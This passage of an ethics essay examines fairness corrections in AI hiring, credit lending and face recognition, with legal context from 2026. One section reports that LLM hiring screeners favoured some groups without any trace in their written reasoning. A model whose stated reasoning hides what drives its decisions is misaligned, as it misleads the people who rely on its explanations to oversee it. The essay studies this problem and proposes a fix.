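Most developers have preferred to hide group membership, at first crudely. In 2014 Amazon began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralized those terms but could not rule out that the model would use others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

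Bias in hiring can be harder to detect when a language model makes the decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which candidates to interview, and compared the decisions for candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed any difference. This instruction stopped working when the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points.

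Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models also inferred race from indirect clues such as a candidate's college. There was no sign of this in their written reasoning, so a recruiter who read it would have found nothing wrong.

The remedy works inside the model. As a language model reads text, it represents each piece of it as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks took simple artificial examples that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The line from one average to the other is the direction along which the model represents the trait. When the model then screens CVs, the edit resets every activation to the same position along that line. With *u* as the direction (scaled to length one), *m* as the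 midpoint between the two groups and *a* as the original activation, the edited activation is

a′ = a − (a · u)u + mu

Suppose activations along this direction average 5 for Black candidates and 1 for white candidates. The edit sets every candidate to 3 and leaves whatever the model represents at right angles to the direction unchanged. Deleting the component would instead set everyone to 0, a value that may have been rare in training, and could damage the model's other abilities.

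The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one point, while mostly preserving the models' general performance. It worked on realistic CVs even though the directions came from artificial examples. Its main practical limit is that it requires access to the model's weights, so an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet has to rely on the company that runs it.

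This correction is group-blind, but making it requires information about race. Someone must label examples by race to find the direction, then test the model with names that suggest race to check that the edit worked. The edited model still scores every applicant by the same rule, so the displaced GATB applicant's complaint does not apply.

The Kantian argument from aid does not support leaving this bias uncorrected, even though it favours groups that employers have often discriminated against. Nobody decided to help anyone, nobody can explain the size of the preference, and it appears or disappears depending on the wording of the prompt. A white candidate who loses an interview because of it could not get even the honest explanation that the GATB committee wanted applicants to have.

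### Whether hiding race is enough

A model that isn't given race can still disadvantage candidates of one race through proxies, in two ways that call for different responses. It may infer race from a candidate's college and then respond to the race. This is indirect judgment by race, and removing the race direction deals with it fairly well. The model may also penalize something in its own right, such as a gap in employment, that happens to burden one group more. Removing the race direction doesn't change this penalty, because the penalty never depended on race.

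Employment gaps are at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, the first lawsuit to challenge AI screening software broadly. Workday sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organizations. The plaintiffs say that its tools screened out Black applicants, women and people over 40. They also allege that the software can reject people for "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, including gaps in their work history. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss that claim in June 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the claims, saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

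For a Kantian, the defence of blindness in the first half of Workday's reply is incomplete. Suppose an applicant spent a year in treatment for cancer. Lowering her score for the missing year expresses no contempt for disabled people, and the model may have no data about her illness. Still, an employer who could have found out that the rule excludes people for having been ill, but chose not to, is acting on something close to the maxim of indifference that Kant rejects. Respect would require the employer to ask whether a gap predicts worse work and to let her explain it. The second half of the reply, about testing, matters more than the first, provided the tests would detect this sort of rule.

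Hiding group membership can make matters worse. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a French trial in which some employers received CVs without names or addresses. The participating firms became less likely to interview minority candidates, partly because firms willing to take part had been treating those candidates relatively well. Recruiters also seem to have made allowances for a patchy record when they knew that a candidate came from a disadvantaged neighbourhood, which they could not do with anonymous CVs.

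Hiding race from the model respects applicants where knowing their race could only distort the judgement, as with a name at the top of an otherwise identical CV. It falls short where the employer needs to know about a person's circumstances to read their record correctly, though even then the useful fact is usually the circumstance rather than the race. For example, a hospital letter explains a missing year better than a demographic category does. Employers also have good reason to collect group data for audits while keeping it from the model, because without it they cannot find out which groups the model excludes.

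### What the corrections do, and what they express

A utilitarian will judge score adjustment by who gets work and how well they do it. Of every 100 minority applicants in the worked example, the single cut-off refers 16 and the within-group rule refers 50. About 15 of the additional 34 are able by the majority's standard. On average, the 34 would perform about 0.16 standard deviations below the majority average. This loss is small because the test predicts performance only weakly, so departing from it makes little difference. If a job does more good for a person who has few other offers, the adjustment could well raise total well-being, even after counting the majority applicants who lose places when jobs are scarce.

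The case is weaker at the level of rules. Employers who distrust a referral may discount everyone in the favoured group, including those who needed no adjustment, and the public will trust the agency less if it discovers a hidden conversion. A better test would avoid these problems and improve hiring in every group. On utilitarian grounds, I would roughly rank a better test first, an open adjustment second, and a raw cut-off on a weak test last, though the order of the last two depends on how people respond.

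The utilitarian view of the activation edit depends on discrimination in the rest of the labour market. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 80,000 fictitious applications to large companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. A utilitarian could therefore see some value in a model that favours Black applicants. But the model's preference is a poor way to offset this discrimination, because it reaches 12 points under one prompt and vanishes under another, and it isn't measured on the same scale as the gap in replies. Removing the preference and dealing with discriminating employers directly is more likely to work.

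Virtue ethicists will care about honesty when scores are adjusted by race and about self-knowledge when race is hidden from the model. The officials who ran the GATB conversion deserve credit for wanting to be fair to people whom the test served badly, but they also let a misleading number stand for years. Officials with practical wisdom would have foreseen that employers were bound to find out and that Black workers would then bear much of the suspicion.

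Hiding race from a model can express a modest kind of virtue. An orchestra that auditions musicians behind a screen admits that its members might not hear a woman fairly if they could see her, and takes a precaution against it. The same precaution can become an evasion if a company removes race from its model just to say it did, and never checks the results. A good recruiter also stays alert to exceptional cases. That is difficult when software sorts thousands of CVs before anyone reads one, so designers have to build in a way to catch these cases, for example by sending applicants with unusual histories to a human reader instead of to the bottom of the list.

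### What US employment law allows

The 1991 ban rules out the GATB method for employment tests. Courts have barely considered whether a language model's rating of a CV counts as a "test", but a vendor who set separate cut-offs by race would be taking a serious risk. The activation edit is probably safer, because it applies the same operation to everyone and removes the influence of race.

Employers must also consider disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

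On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interpreted disparate-impact liability much more narrowly. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that unequal effects can create liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. Plaintiffs must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and any alternative they propose must serve the employer just as well, including in cost.

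The memo's central example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel infers that disparate-impact law pushes employers towards decisions based on race. But the *Ricci* majority also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, and this distinction between before and after the test is more useful to developers. A Kantian can support it too, since people who have studied for an exam have a claim to its results that nobody has before the rules are settled.

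Morally, the memo's reading is too narrow. It treats disparate impact as a way of detecting ill will, but a vendor can exclude thousands of able people through carelessness alone. A Kantian would condemn indifference as well as malice, and a utilitarian would count the lost jobs whatever the vendor's motive. The memo also leaves developers with conflicting legal risks, because refusing an equally good model with a smaller disparity is evidence of discrimination, yet the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who adopts the fairer model would be wise to have another reason for it, such as better prediction of job performance, and to write that reason down.

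The memo has not changed the statute, and private and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports an objection from former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the memo relies on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The EEOC has nonetheless moved in the same direction as the memo. On 30 June it announced that it had withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, although the Supreme Court decisions permitting some such plans still stand (J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on selection procedures, according to Law360's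 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The Workday case continues under several laws. The memo does not affect one of its main claims, age discrimination, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address. More than 15,000 people have joined that claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims, which it said could cover millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that each customer switches on and configures the tools. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

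Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that some employers are unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unequal effects. Stopping would be a mistake on any of the three theories. The bias that Karvonen and Marks found was against white and male candidates, whom Title VII protects on the same terms as everyone else, and it did not appear in the models' explanations. An employer that had stopped comparing interview rates by race and sex would have had no way of finding it.

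## Lending: accurate data about an unjust past

The hiring models favoured some candidates for reasons unrelated to the job, so employers lost nothing by removing the preference. It is harder to say what is wrong with a credit model that is never given an applicant's race and predicts repayment correctly, but refuses more Black applicants than white ones because the Black applicants have less wealth. Banks and federal agencies kept earlier generations of Black families out of the mortgage market, but the applicants the model refuses really are more likely to default.

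Anyone who thinks fairness requires only calibration will find nothing to correct here, and some lenders take a similar view. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators with fair-lending experience. One lawyer said that their institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and treats the model as low risk if it does not widen the difference between groups. Philosophers of law who reject this view disagree about whether the problem is what happened to the applicants or what refusing them loans will do to society.

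### Compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) focuses mainly on cases where injustice has made people's circumstances worse and the records describe those circumstances correctly. For example, better record-keeping would not help someone whose low income is already recorded accurately.

In one of Hellman's examples, Darnell earns less than he otherwise would because employers have turned him down for being Black. A lender then refuses him a home loan because of traits that this discrimination has affected, such as his credit history. The lender has *compounded* the injustice, meaning that it based its decision on the injustice or its direct effects and made the victim's loss worse. A life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her is a clearer case. The insurer's prediction is accurate, since abused women are more likely to die while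 the policy runs, but the higher premium adds a financial loss to the harm she has already suffered.

Hellman's principle gives a reason against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's own experience of abuse explains the behaviour. In lending, the principle might change the decision only for applicants who fall slightly short of the usual standard. The lender doesn't need proof that each of them suffered an injustice. Good grounds for suspecting it are enough, though the principle carries less weight when the evidence is weaker.

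### Patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021) offers a consequentialist alternative in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, arguing that inequality that follows race does more harm than equally large inequality that doesn't, and that lenders who rely on accurate predictions help sustain the racial pattern.

Once people notice that race is correlated with lower income or skill, they start to use it as a sign of both. People who expect to be judged this way have less reason to train for jobs they don't think they will get, which preserves the original difference. Segregation makes this worse because a poor family's neighbours and relatives are often poor too and have little money or influence to share. Stigma then leads the public to regard the group's hardship as normal.

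Eidelson thinks the case for breaking up the pattern would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. Even a lender that knew exactly who would repay would lend less to the poorer group. Imperfect prediction makes the problem worse, because good borrowers in that group have more in common with people who default and are therefore harder to recognize.

The two accounts can favour different people. Suppose a white applicant has no savings because a guardian stole them, and a Black applicant has none because of an honest business failure. The worry about compounding injustice applies to the white applicant, and the worry about patterned inequality to the Black applicant. Hellman leaves open whether there is a reason not to compound misfortune as well. Eidelson accepts a separate reason to avoid burdening people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, which would cover both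 applicants. But he doubts that this reason can explain why discrimination law protects particular groups.

### May a lender use the truth?

A lender can object that it did not hold down Darnell's wages and that its beliefs about his finances are true. If somebody has to pay for the discrimination, it should be the employers who discriminated or the state that let them.

Hellman replies that the lender is responsible for its own decision, though not for the earlier injustice. It chooses which facts to use and how much weight to give them, knowing that some of them result from injustice. Eidelson thinks this oversimplifies. He considers a company that opens branches wherever it finds unmet demand, one of which happens to be beside a shop struggling after a robbery. The company makes the victim's loss worse, but the robbery plays no part in its reasons. A lender that asks about savings is in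 a similar position, because savings would help people keep up their payments even in a perfectly just society. The insurer is different because it uses the abuse itself. On this view, the insurer's decision troubles us because the insurer seems comfortable with the abuse.

Eidelson reports Hellman's response that their intuitions may simply differ here. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also doubts that compounding is a distinct wrong. He argues that someone can compound an injustice without disrespecting its victim, and that a separate duty of proportionality explains whatever is wrong in such cases.

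The robbery example weakens the charge that every lender who uses savings is complicit in past discrimination. But a bank that refused mortgages across the neighbourhood where Darnell's parents lived can't use this objection, because it helped cause his lack of wealth. It may owe his family the kind of repair that the kidney patients received.

The objection does not fully defend even an innocent lender. Such a lender may be entitled to refuse loans that will probably fail, but it can choose which accurate data to base its predictions on. An applicant's savings, rent payments and monthly cash flow may all predict repayment, and using some of them may exclude fewer Black applicants than using others. A lender should find out whether reducing the disparity requires any loss of accuracy before asking how much accuracy it should give up.

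### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can often reduce the disparity between groups while giving up very little accuracy. Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. This happens because inputs such as income, savings and rent payments carry much of the same information about repayment, so a model can rely more on one and less on another without making many more mistakes. But it will make some of its mistakes about different people, which can change the disparity between groups.

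A thorough search for a less discriminatory alternative might go as follows.

1. The lender decides how to measure performance and disparity, and how much performance it is willing to lose, before it sees any results.
2. It trains its usual model and tests it on past borrowers whose records it kept out of the training data.
3. It trains many alternatives with different inputs and settings. None of them receives race.
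4. It discards every alternative that loses more performance than it decided to allow.
5. Among the rest, it picks the one with the smallest disparity, ruling out any that only level down by refusing more white applicants.
6. It tests the winner on fresh records, because the best of several thousand candidates probably owes some of its success to luck.

In an invented example, a lender tests three models on 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants. Each model approves 5,000 of them. A repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000. The cash-flow model replaces the length of an applicant's credit history with a record of money going into and out of their bank account. The wealth-blind model makes the same change and also ignores savings and home ownership.

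| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Black rate ÷ white rate | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,400 (55%) | 600 (30%) | 0.55 | 250 | $2.50 million |
| Cash-flow | 4,240 (53%) | 760 (38%) | 0.72 | 252 | $2.48 million |
| Wealth-blind | 4,120 (51.5%) | 880 (44%) | 0.85 | 300 | $2.00 million |

The cash-flow model approves 160 more Black applicants and costs the lender $20,000, or 0.8% of its profit. A lender willing to give up 1% of its profit will adopt the model, but one unwilling to give up any will keep the original to save $125 for each additional Black applicant approved. The wealth-blind model costs 20% of the profit because it ignores wealth, which helps predict repayment.

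New kinds of data don't always reduce the disparity. Hellman imagines Darnell's lender replacing income with credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have hurt him on all three, since low pay and stress can affect a person's debts, health and chances of marrying. The lender therefore has to measure how each alternative affects the disparity.

Multiplicity also makes some refusals look arbitrary, since an equally accurate model might have approved the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Creel and Hellman that such arbitrariness can be a moral problem if it shuts someone out everywhere, but is not one in itself. If all lenders bought the same "fairest" model, the people it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to borrow.

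### How lenders search in practice

In the 2026 study, every participant who worked at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit, and Black and colleagues found that such institutions almost always had procedures for testing models. Their searches for fairer models varied far more. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. With 20 inputs, this produces 20 alternatives, although more than a million combinations are possible. Drop-one analysis would also miss the cash-flow model, which adds an input as well as removing one. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

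Fear of disparate treatment liability makes bias in lending models harder to correct. Many firms withhold demographic data from the people who build their models, and some also withhold the results of bias tests. One engineer said that the builders would be told to change a model without knowing how. One firm gives builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because repeated runs might let them infer applicants' race. Except for mortgages, lenders generally don't have borrowers' self-reported race, so testers estimate it, commonly from surnames and addresses.

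Executives usually decide whether to adopt the fairer model, and many participants told Black and colleagues that their firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, was meaningful. Another asked why a firm that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. That is a good question, because the firm already tolerates losses of that size.

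Participants said they worried more about regulators' regular examinations than about lawsuits. This worry led firms to run the tests, but it also encouraged them to document a search without trying very hard to find anything. One engineer said many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching. The study did not include small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have made their employers look better than they are, so typical practice could be worse.

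### What the theories ask of a lender

In the example, all three theories support looking for the cash-flow model and adopting it. A utilitarian must consider the 160 white applicants who lose loans as well as the 160 Black applicants who gain them. The lender's costs are trivial, so the change is worth making if it weakens a harmful pattern or if credit does more good for families with little wealth. Both seem likely, but the lender should check them where it can.

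A Kantian will object to a lender that could easily find out whether it is excluding people needlessly but prefers not to know. White applicants who lose out when the lender changes models can't reasonably claim a right to the original, since the new one predicts about as well. The lender still applies one rule to everyone and judges applicants by their own finances, which avoids most of the dispute about treating people as individuals. Some Kantians may still object that it chose the rule partly for its effect on racial groups. The lender can answer that it chose the rule to stop excluding people needlessly, and that it would do the same for any group.

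Virtue ethicists will care whether the search is sincere. One lawyer told Black and colleagues about asking coworkers, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?" That question is a fair test of a firm that trains 20 weak alternatives, rejects them all and files a memo. An honest firm would also write down its tolerance before the search, since it could otherwise pick a tolerance afterwards that lets it keep the model it already wanted.

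The agreement does not extend to the wealth-blind model. Compared with the cash-flow model, it approves 120 more Black applicants, causes 48 more defaults and costs another $480,000, or $4,000 for each of the 120. A utilitarian would probably refuse to pay that, unless many lenders together could do much more to break up the pattern than one lender can. The money might do more good as grants towards deposits for poor families. Eidelson makes a similar point about employers, who might help the worst-off more by giving them money than by relaxing a hiring standard.

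Those who accept the duty not to compound injustice have a reason to go further, at least for applicants near the cut-off. But the duty doesn't specify how much profit to give up or how many defaults to accept. The Kantian duty to help is no more exact, because it leaves the lender free to help in some other way. A bank that caused part of the disadvantage has less freedom to choose how to help, but a loan that is likely to fail is a poor way to repair the disadvantage. A lender with practical wisdom might offer smaller loans to applicants just below the cut-off and raise the limit if they repay.

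Competition makes any costly correction harder. Hellman notes that an insurer which ignores past abuse may lose customers to competitors that don't, and concludes that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. A lender that gave up 20% of its profit would face similar pressure.

### When more loans do harm

Much early research on fairness looked at a single round of decisions and took it for granted that raising a group's approval rate would help the group. Liu and colleagues challenged this in 2018 with the model of changing credit scores described earlier. In their simulations with real credit data, a repaid loan raised the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150. If *p* is the probability that a borrower repays, the expected change is

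75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. The lender in their main simulation lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repayment, so it needed *p* to be at least 80%. Borrowers between two-thirds and 80% would gain on average from loans that the lender doesn't want to make. A fairness rule that reaches these people helps them, but one that pushes approvals well below two-thirds can leave the group with lower scores than if the lender had ignored fairness.

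The same arithmetic applies to the wealth-blind model. Suppose it approves the original 600 Black applicants and another 280. If 60 of the 280 default, the average score of the 280 rises by about 27 points. If 100 default, it falls by about 5. Either number of defaults is compatible with the table's total of 300, so a lender that checks only approval rates and total defaults can't tell whether it is helping the people it meant to help. It needs to track repayments separately for each group.

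D'Amour and colleagues later simulated lending and two other systems over many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), and showed that analysing a single step gives an incomplete picture of the long-term effects. Valdrighi and colleagues (2026) found that the lender's costs can also change over time, with a fairer policy eventually costing less. These are still models, and a credit score measures only part of what a default does to a family. Eidelson accepts that if relaxed mortgage rules led many new borrowers to lose their homes, his own theory's concern about patterned inequality could favour the stricter rules, despite their larger disparity.

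### US lending law after the 2026 rule

Two federal laws directly forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all credit, including car loans and credit cards. Regulators can examine lenders without waiting for a complaint, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly has to wait for one.

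Federal policy turned against disparate-impact claims in 2025. On 23 April, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also announced in a memo that it would not pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues say the memo essentially ended the bureau's disparate-impact reviews before it had changed any regulation.

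The April 2026 rule that removed the effects test amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB proposed the rule in November 2025 and adopted it unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who can benefit from special purpose credit programmes. These programmes let lenders offer credit to groups that might otherwise not get it, so the rule limits lenders' freedom to help a racial group explicitly as well as their liability for unequal effects.

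On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, challenged the rule in federal court in Washington, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority (Consumer Finance Monitor). National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect on 21 July.

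According to Black and colleagues, the rule changes the regulation but not the statute, which courts have consistently read as covering disparate impact. Mortgage lenders also remain exposed to disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so they have a clear legal reason to keep searching for less discriminatory models. That reason is weaker for lenders that offer only car loans or credit cards. Before these changes, a lawyer at one regulated institution told the researchers that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

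## Face recognition: how the correcting data are obtained

Developers of face recognition often lack the data they need to correct their models, whereas lenders can usually search for a fairer model using records they already hold. Face recognition models tend to make more mistakes on groups that rarely appear in the training photographs, so a correction may require more photographs of those groups, and some companies have obtained them by methods that are hard to defend. Some critics would also rather the technology stayed bad at recognizing Black people, because police use it to find suspects.

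### Gender Shades and the audit that followed

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The standard sets of test photographs were poorly suited to measuring accuracy on darker-skinned people, because 79.6% of the people in one set and 86.2% in another were lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin, and compared the programs' error rates for four groups. The last column of the table comes from a repeat test in 2018.

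| Program | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

An audit by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, and nearly all its extra errors on darker skin involved women.

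Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* to see what publishing the first results had achieved. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and their errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error had fallen too, so they had not simply equalised performance by making it worse for other groups. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. Public embarrassment probably explains some of the difference between the named and unnamed companies, though the named companies also knew which test they would face.

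### What government tests show now

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognizing them. A recognition program gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. It can miss a true match or wrongly match photographs of two different people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition programs for demographic differences. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that in 2019 the institute's team searched an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots and found more false matches for African American women. Some programs avoided this, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate. In March 2025, even the top performer still had a false match rate among West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate among Eastern European men between 35 and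 50, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the Federation of American Scientists.

Adding more faces to the training data will not fix every error. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on image quality, and a camera that underexposes dark skin will cause more of them. Better lighting is the remedy for these errors. False matches occur even in excellent photographs, when a program gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group. One possible reason is that the training images under-represented that group, in which case adding more of its faces may help.

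Small differences also grow when police compare one photograph with a whole database. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability *m* of producing a false match, a simple model gives the chance of at least one false match among *N* strangers as

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

Suppose *N* is 100,000 and *m* is one in ten million for one group but one in 200,000 for another. The chance of a false match is about 1% for the first group and 39% for the second. NIST warns that some programs search in ways this model does not describe, but the model shows how a seemingly negligible error rate can matter a great deal in a police search.

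### Faces from the street and from the web

In October 2019, former contractors who had collected face scans for Google through the staffing firm Randstad said they were told to find people with darker skin, including students and homeless people who might want a $5 gift card. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019), one said that they chose homeless people as "the least likely to say anything to the media". Workers also said they called the scan a "selfie game" and hurried people through the consent form.

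The scans were for the face-unlock feature of the Pixel 4 phone. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* reports that Google's executives said they wanted the feature to work across skin tones and face shapes. It also cites a source who said that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order in Atlanta. Google suspended the programme, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019).

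IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, released in January 2019, contained about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with labels for features such as skin colour and facial proportions. IBM offered it to researchers as a way to make face recognition fairer. In March 2019, NBC News reported that people in the photographs had not known they were in the dataset. The photographers had published their work under licences that allowed reuse, but such a licence covers only copyright, and the people pictured may never have agreed to any use of their images.

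*Gender Shades* itself used portraits without asking the people in them. Those people had a much weaker claim to be left alone than a guest at someone's wedding, because they held public office as members of parliament, their parliaments had published the portraits, and the researchers used them to test companies' products.

### When consent counts and when payment exploits

Kant's formula of humanity allows a company to collect images of people's faces if they knowingly and freely agree. They need to know at least that the company is recording their face, what it will use the recording for, and how long it will keep it. They must be able to refuse without losing anything they are entitled to. Since they can't change their face like a password, they should also be able to withdraw later where technically possible.

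If the workers' account is accurate, the deception alone makes the Atlanta scans wrong. People can't consent to giving a company their face while believing that they are playing a game, even if they sign a form they haven't read. IBM deceived nobody, but it treated the photographer's permission as the subject's.

The payment is harder to judge. Five dollars for five minutes is $60 an hour, which is good pay for most people. Yet the company also receives a lasting record of a face, and someone who hasn't eaten may agree to terms they would otherwise refuse. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer asked how making such an offer can be worse than making none, if both sides gain and the company could permissibly have made no offer.

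A Kantian can answer that walking past someone does not exploit their need, but basing the price of an offer on that need does. A useful check is whether the company would offer the same terms to an office worker who could easily refuse. If it would, it need not exclude homeless people. Excluding them would deny them income and imply that poverty makes them unable to decide for themselves. In Atlanta, they were reportedly chosen because nobody would hear their complaints, which means the company's agents counted on their lack of power.

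The aim of fairness doesn't excuse the method either. Dark-skinned customers would get a phone that unlocked reliably, but a man sleeping outdoors was unlikely to buy a Pixel 4, which cost $799. Saying that Black people gained from the scans treats a group as one person who bears a burden and then enjoys the benefit. The man whose face was scanned and the customer who unlocks her phone are different people, and she can't consent for him.

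### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian might say that this exaggerates the importance of a few minutes of people's time and a small, harmless lie. If several thousand people lose a little privacy and millions get a product that works for them, well-being rises, and the people scanned are also paid $5.

In the Google case, this argument fails even by utilitarian standards, because it compares the scans only with collecting nothing. The best option was to explain the project honestly and pay people more. If the company needed 5,000 faces, paying $50 each would have cost $225,000 more than the gift cards, a trivial sum for Google, and would have produced the same data. The deception also destroyed trust, and the programme was suspended.

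The theories disagree when honest collection is impossible or very slow. If a police system kept causing wrongful arrests of Black women, and deceiving a thousand volunteers would fix it a year sooner, a utilitarian could approve of the deception, provided nobody found out and the arrests were frequent enough. The Kantian would refuse, and could answer the charge of indifference to the arrested women by pointing out that the police can stop using the system until someone fixes it. Some crimes would then go unsolved, but that burden would fall on those who want the tool rather than on people they have tricked into repairing it. The Kantian answer seems better whenever the police can suspend the system, which is most of the time.

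### Asking people first

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, shows that developers can get varied photographs honestly. It contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. Participants received detailed information about the project and its risks before they agreed (Scimex, *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*), and they were paid (Engadget, *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*).

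Developers use the images to test computer vision programs, including those that detect or compare faces. The dataset records the camera and lighting as well as facts about the person, so a tester can try to find out why a program performs better on some images than on others. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that some programs did worse for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and traces part of the difference to a greater variety of hairstyles. This is more useful to an engineer than knowing only that there is a gap between women and men, because it suggests which photographs to collect next.

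The dataset was difficult and expensive to make, and 2,000 people are enough to test a modern recognition model but far too few to train one, which may take millions of images. A company can therefore train its product on faces taken from the web and then test it on freely given ones. That is better than not testing it, but it does not solve IBM's problem, because the people in the training images still have not consented.

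The British government's National Physical Laboratory faced a similar difficulty in its 2025 evaluation of police software. It used photographs of 401 actors, extras and teenage police cadets who had given informed consent. It also needed a large database to imitate a real search, so the Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 other people. Reducing wrongful matches is one of the more defensible uses of custody photographs, but the test still depended on pictures taken under compulsion.

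### Race and health data under the EU AI Act

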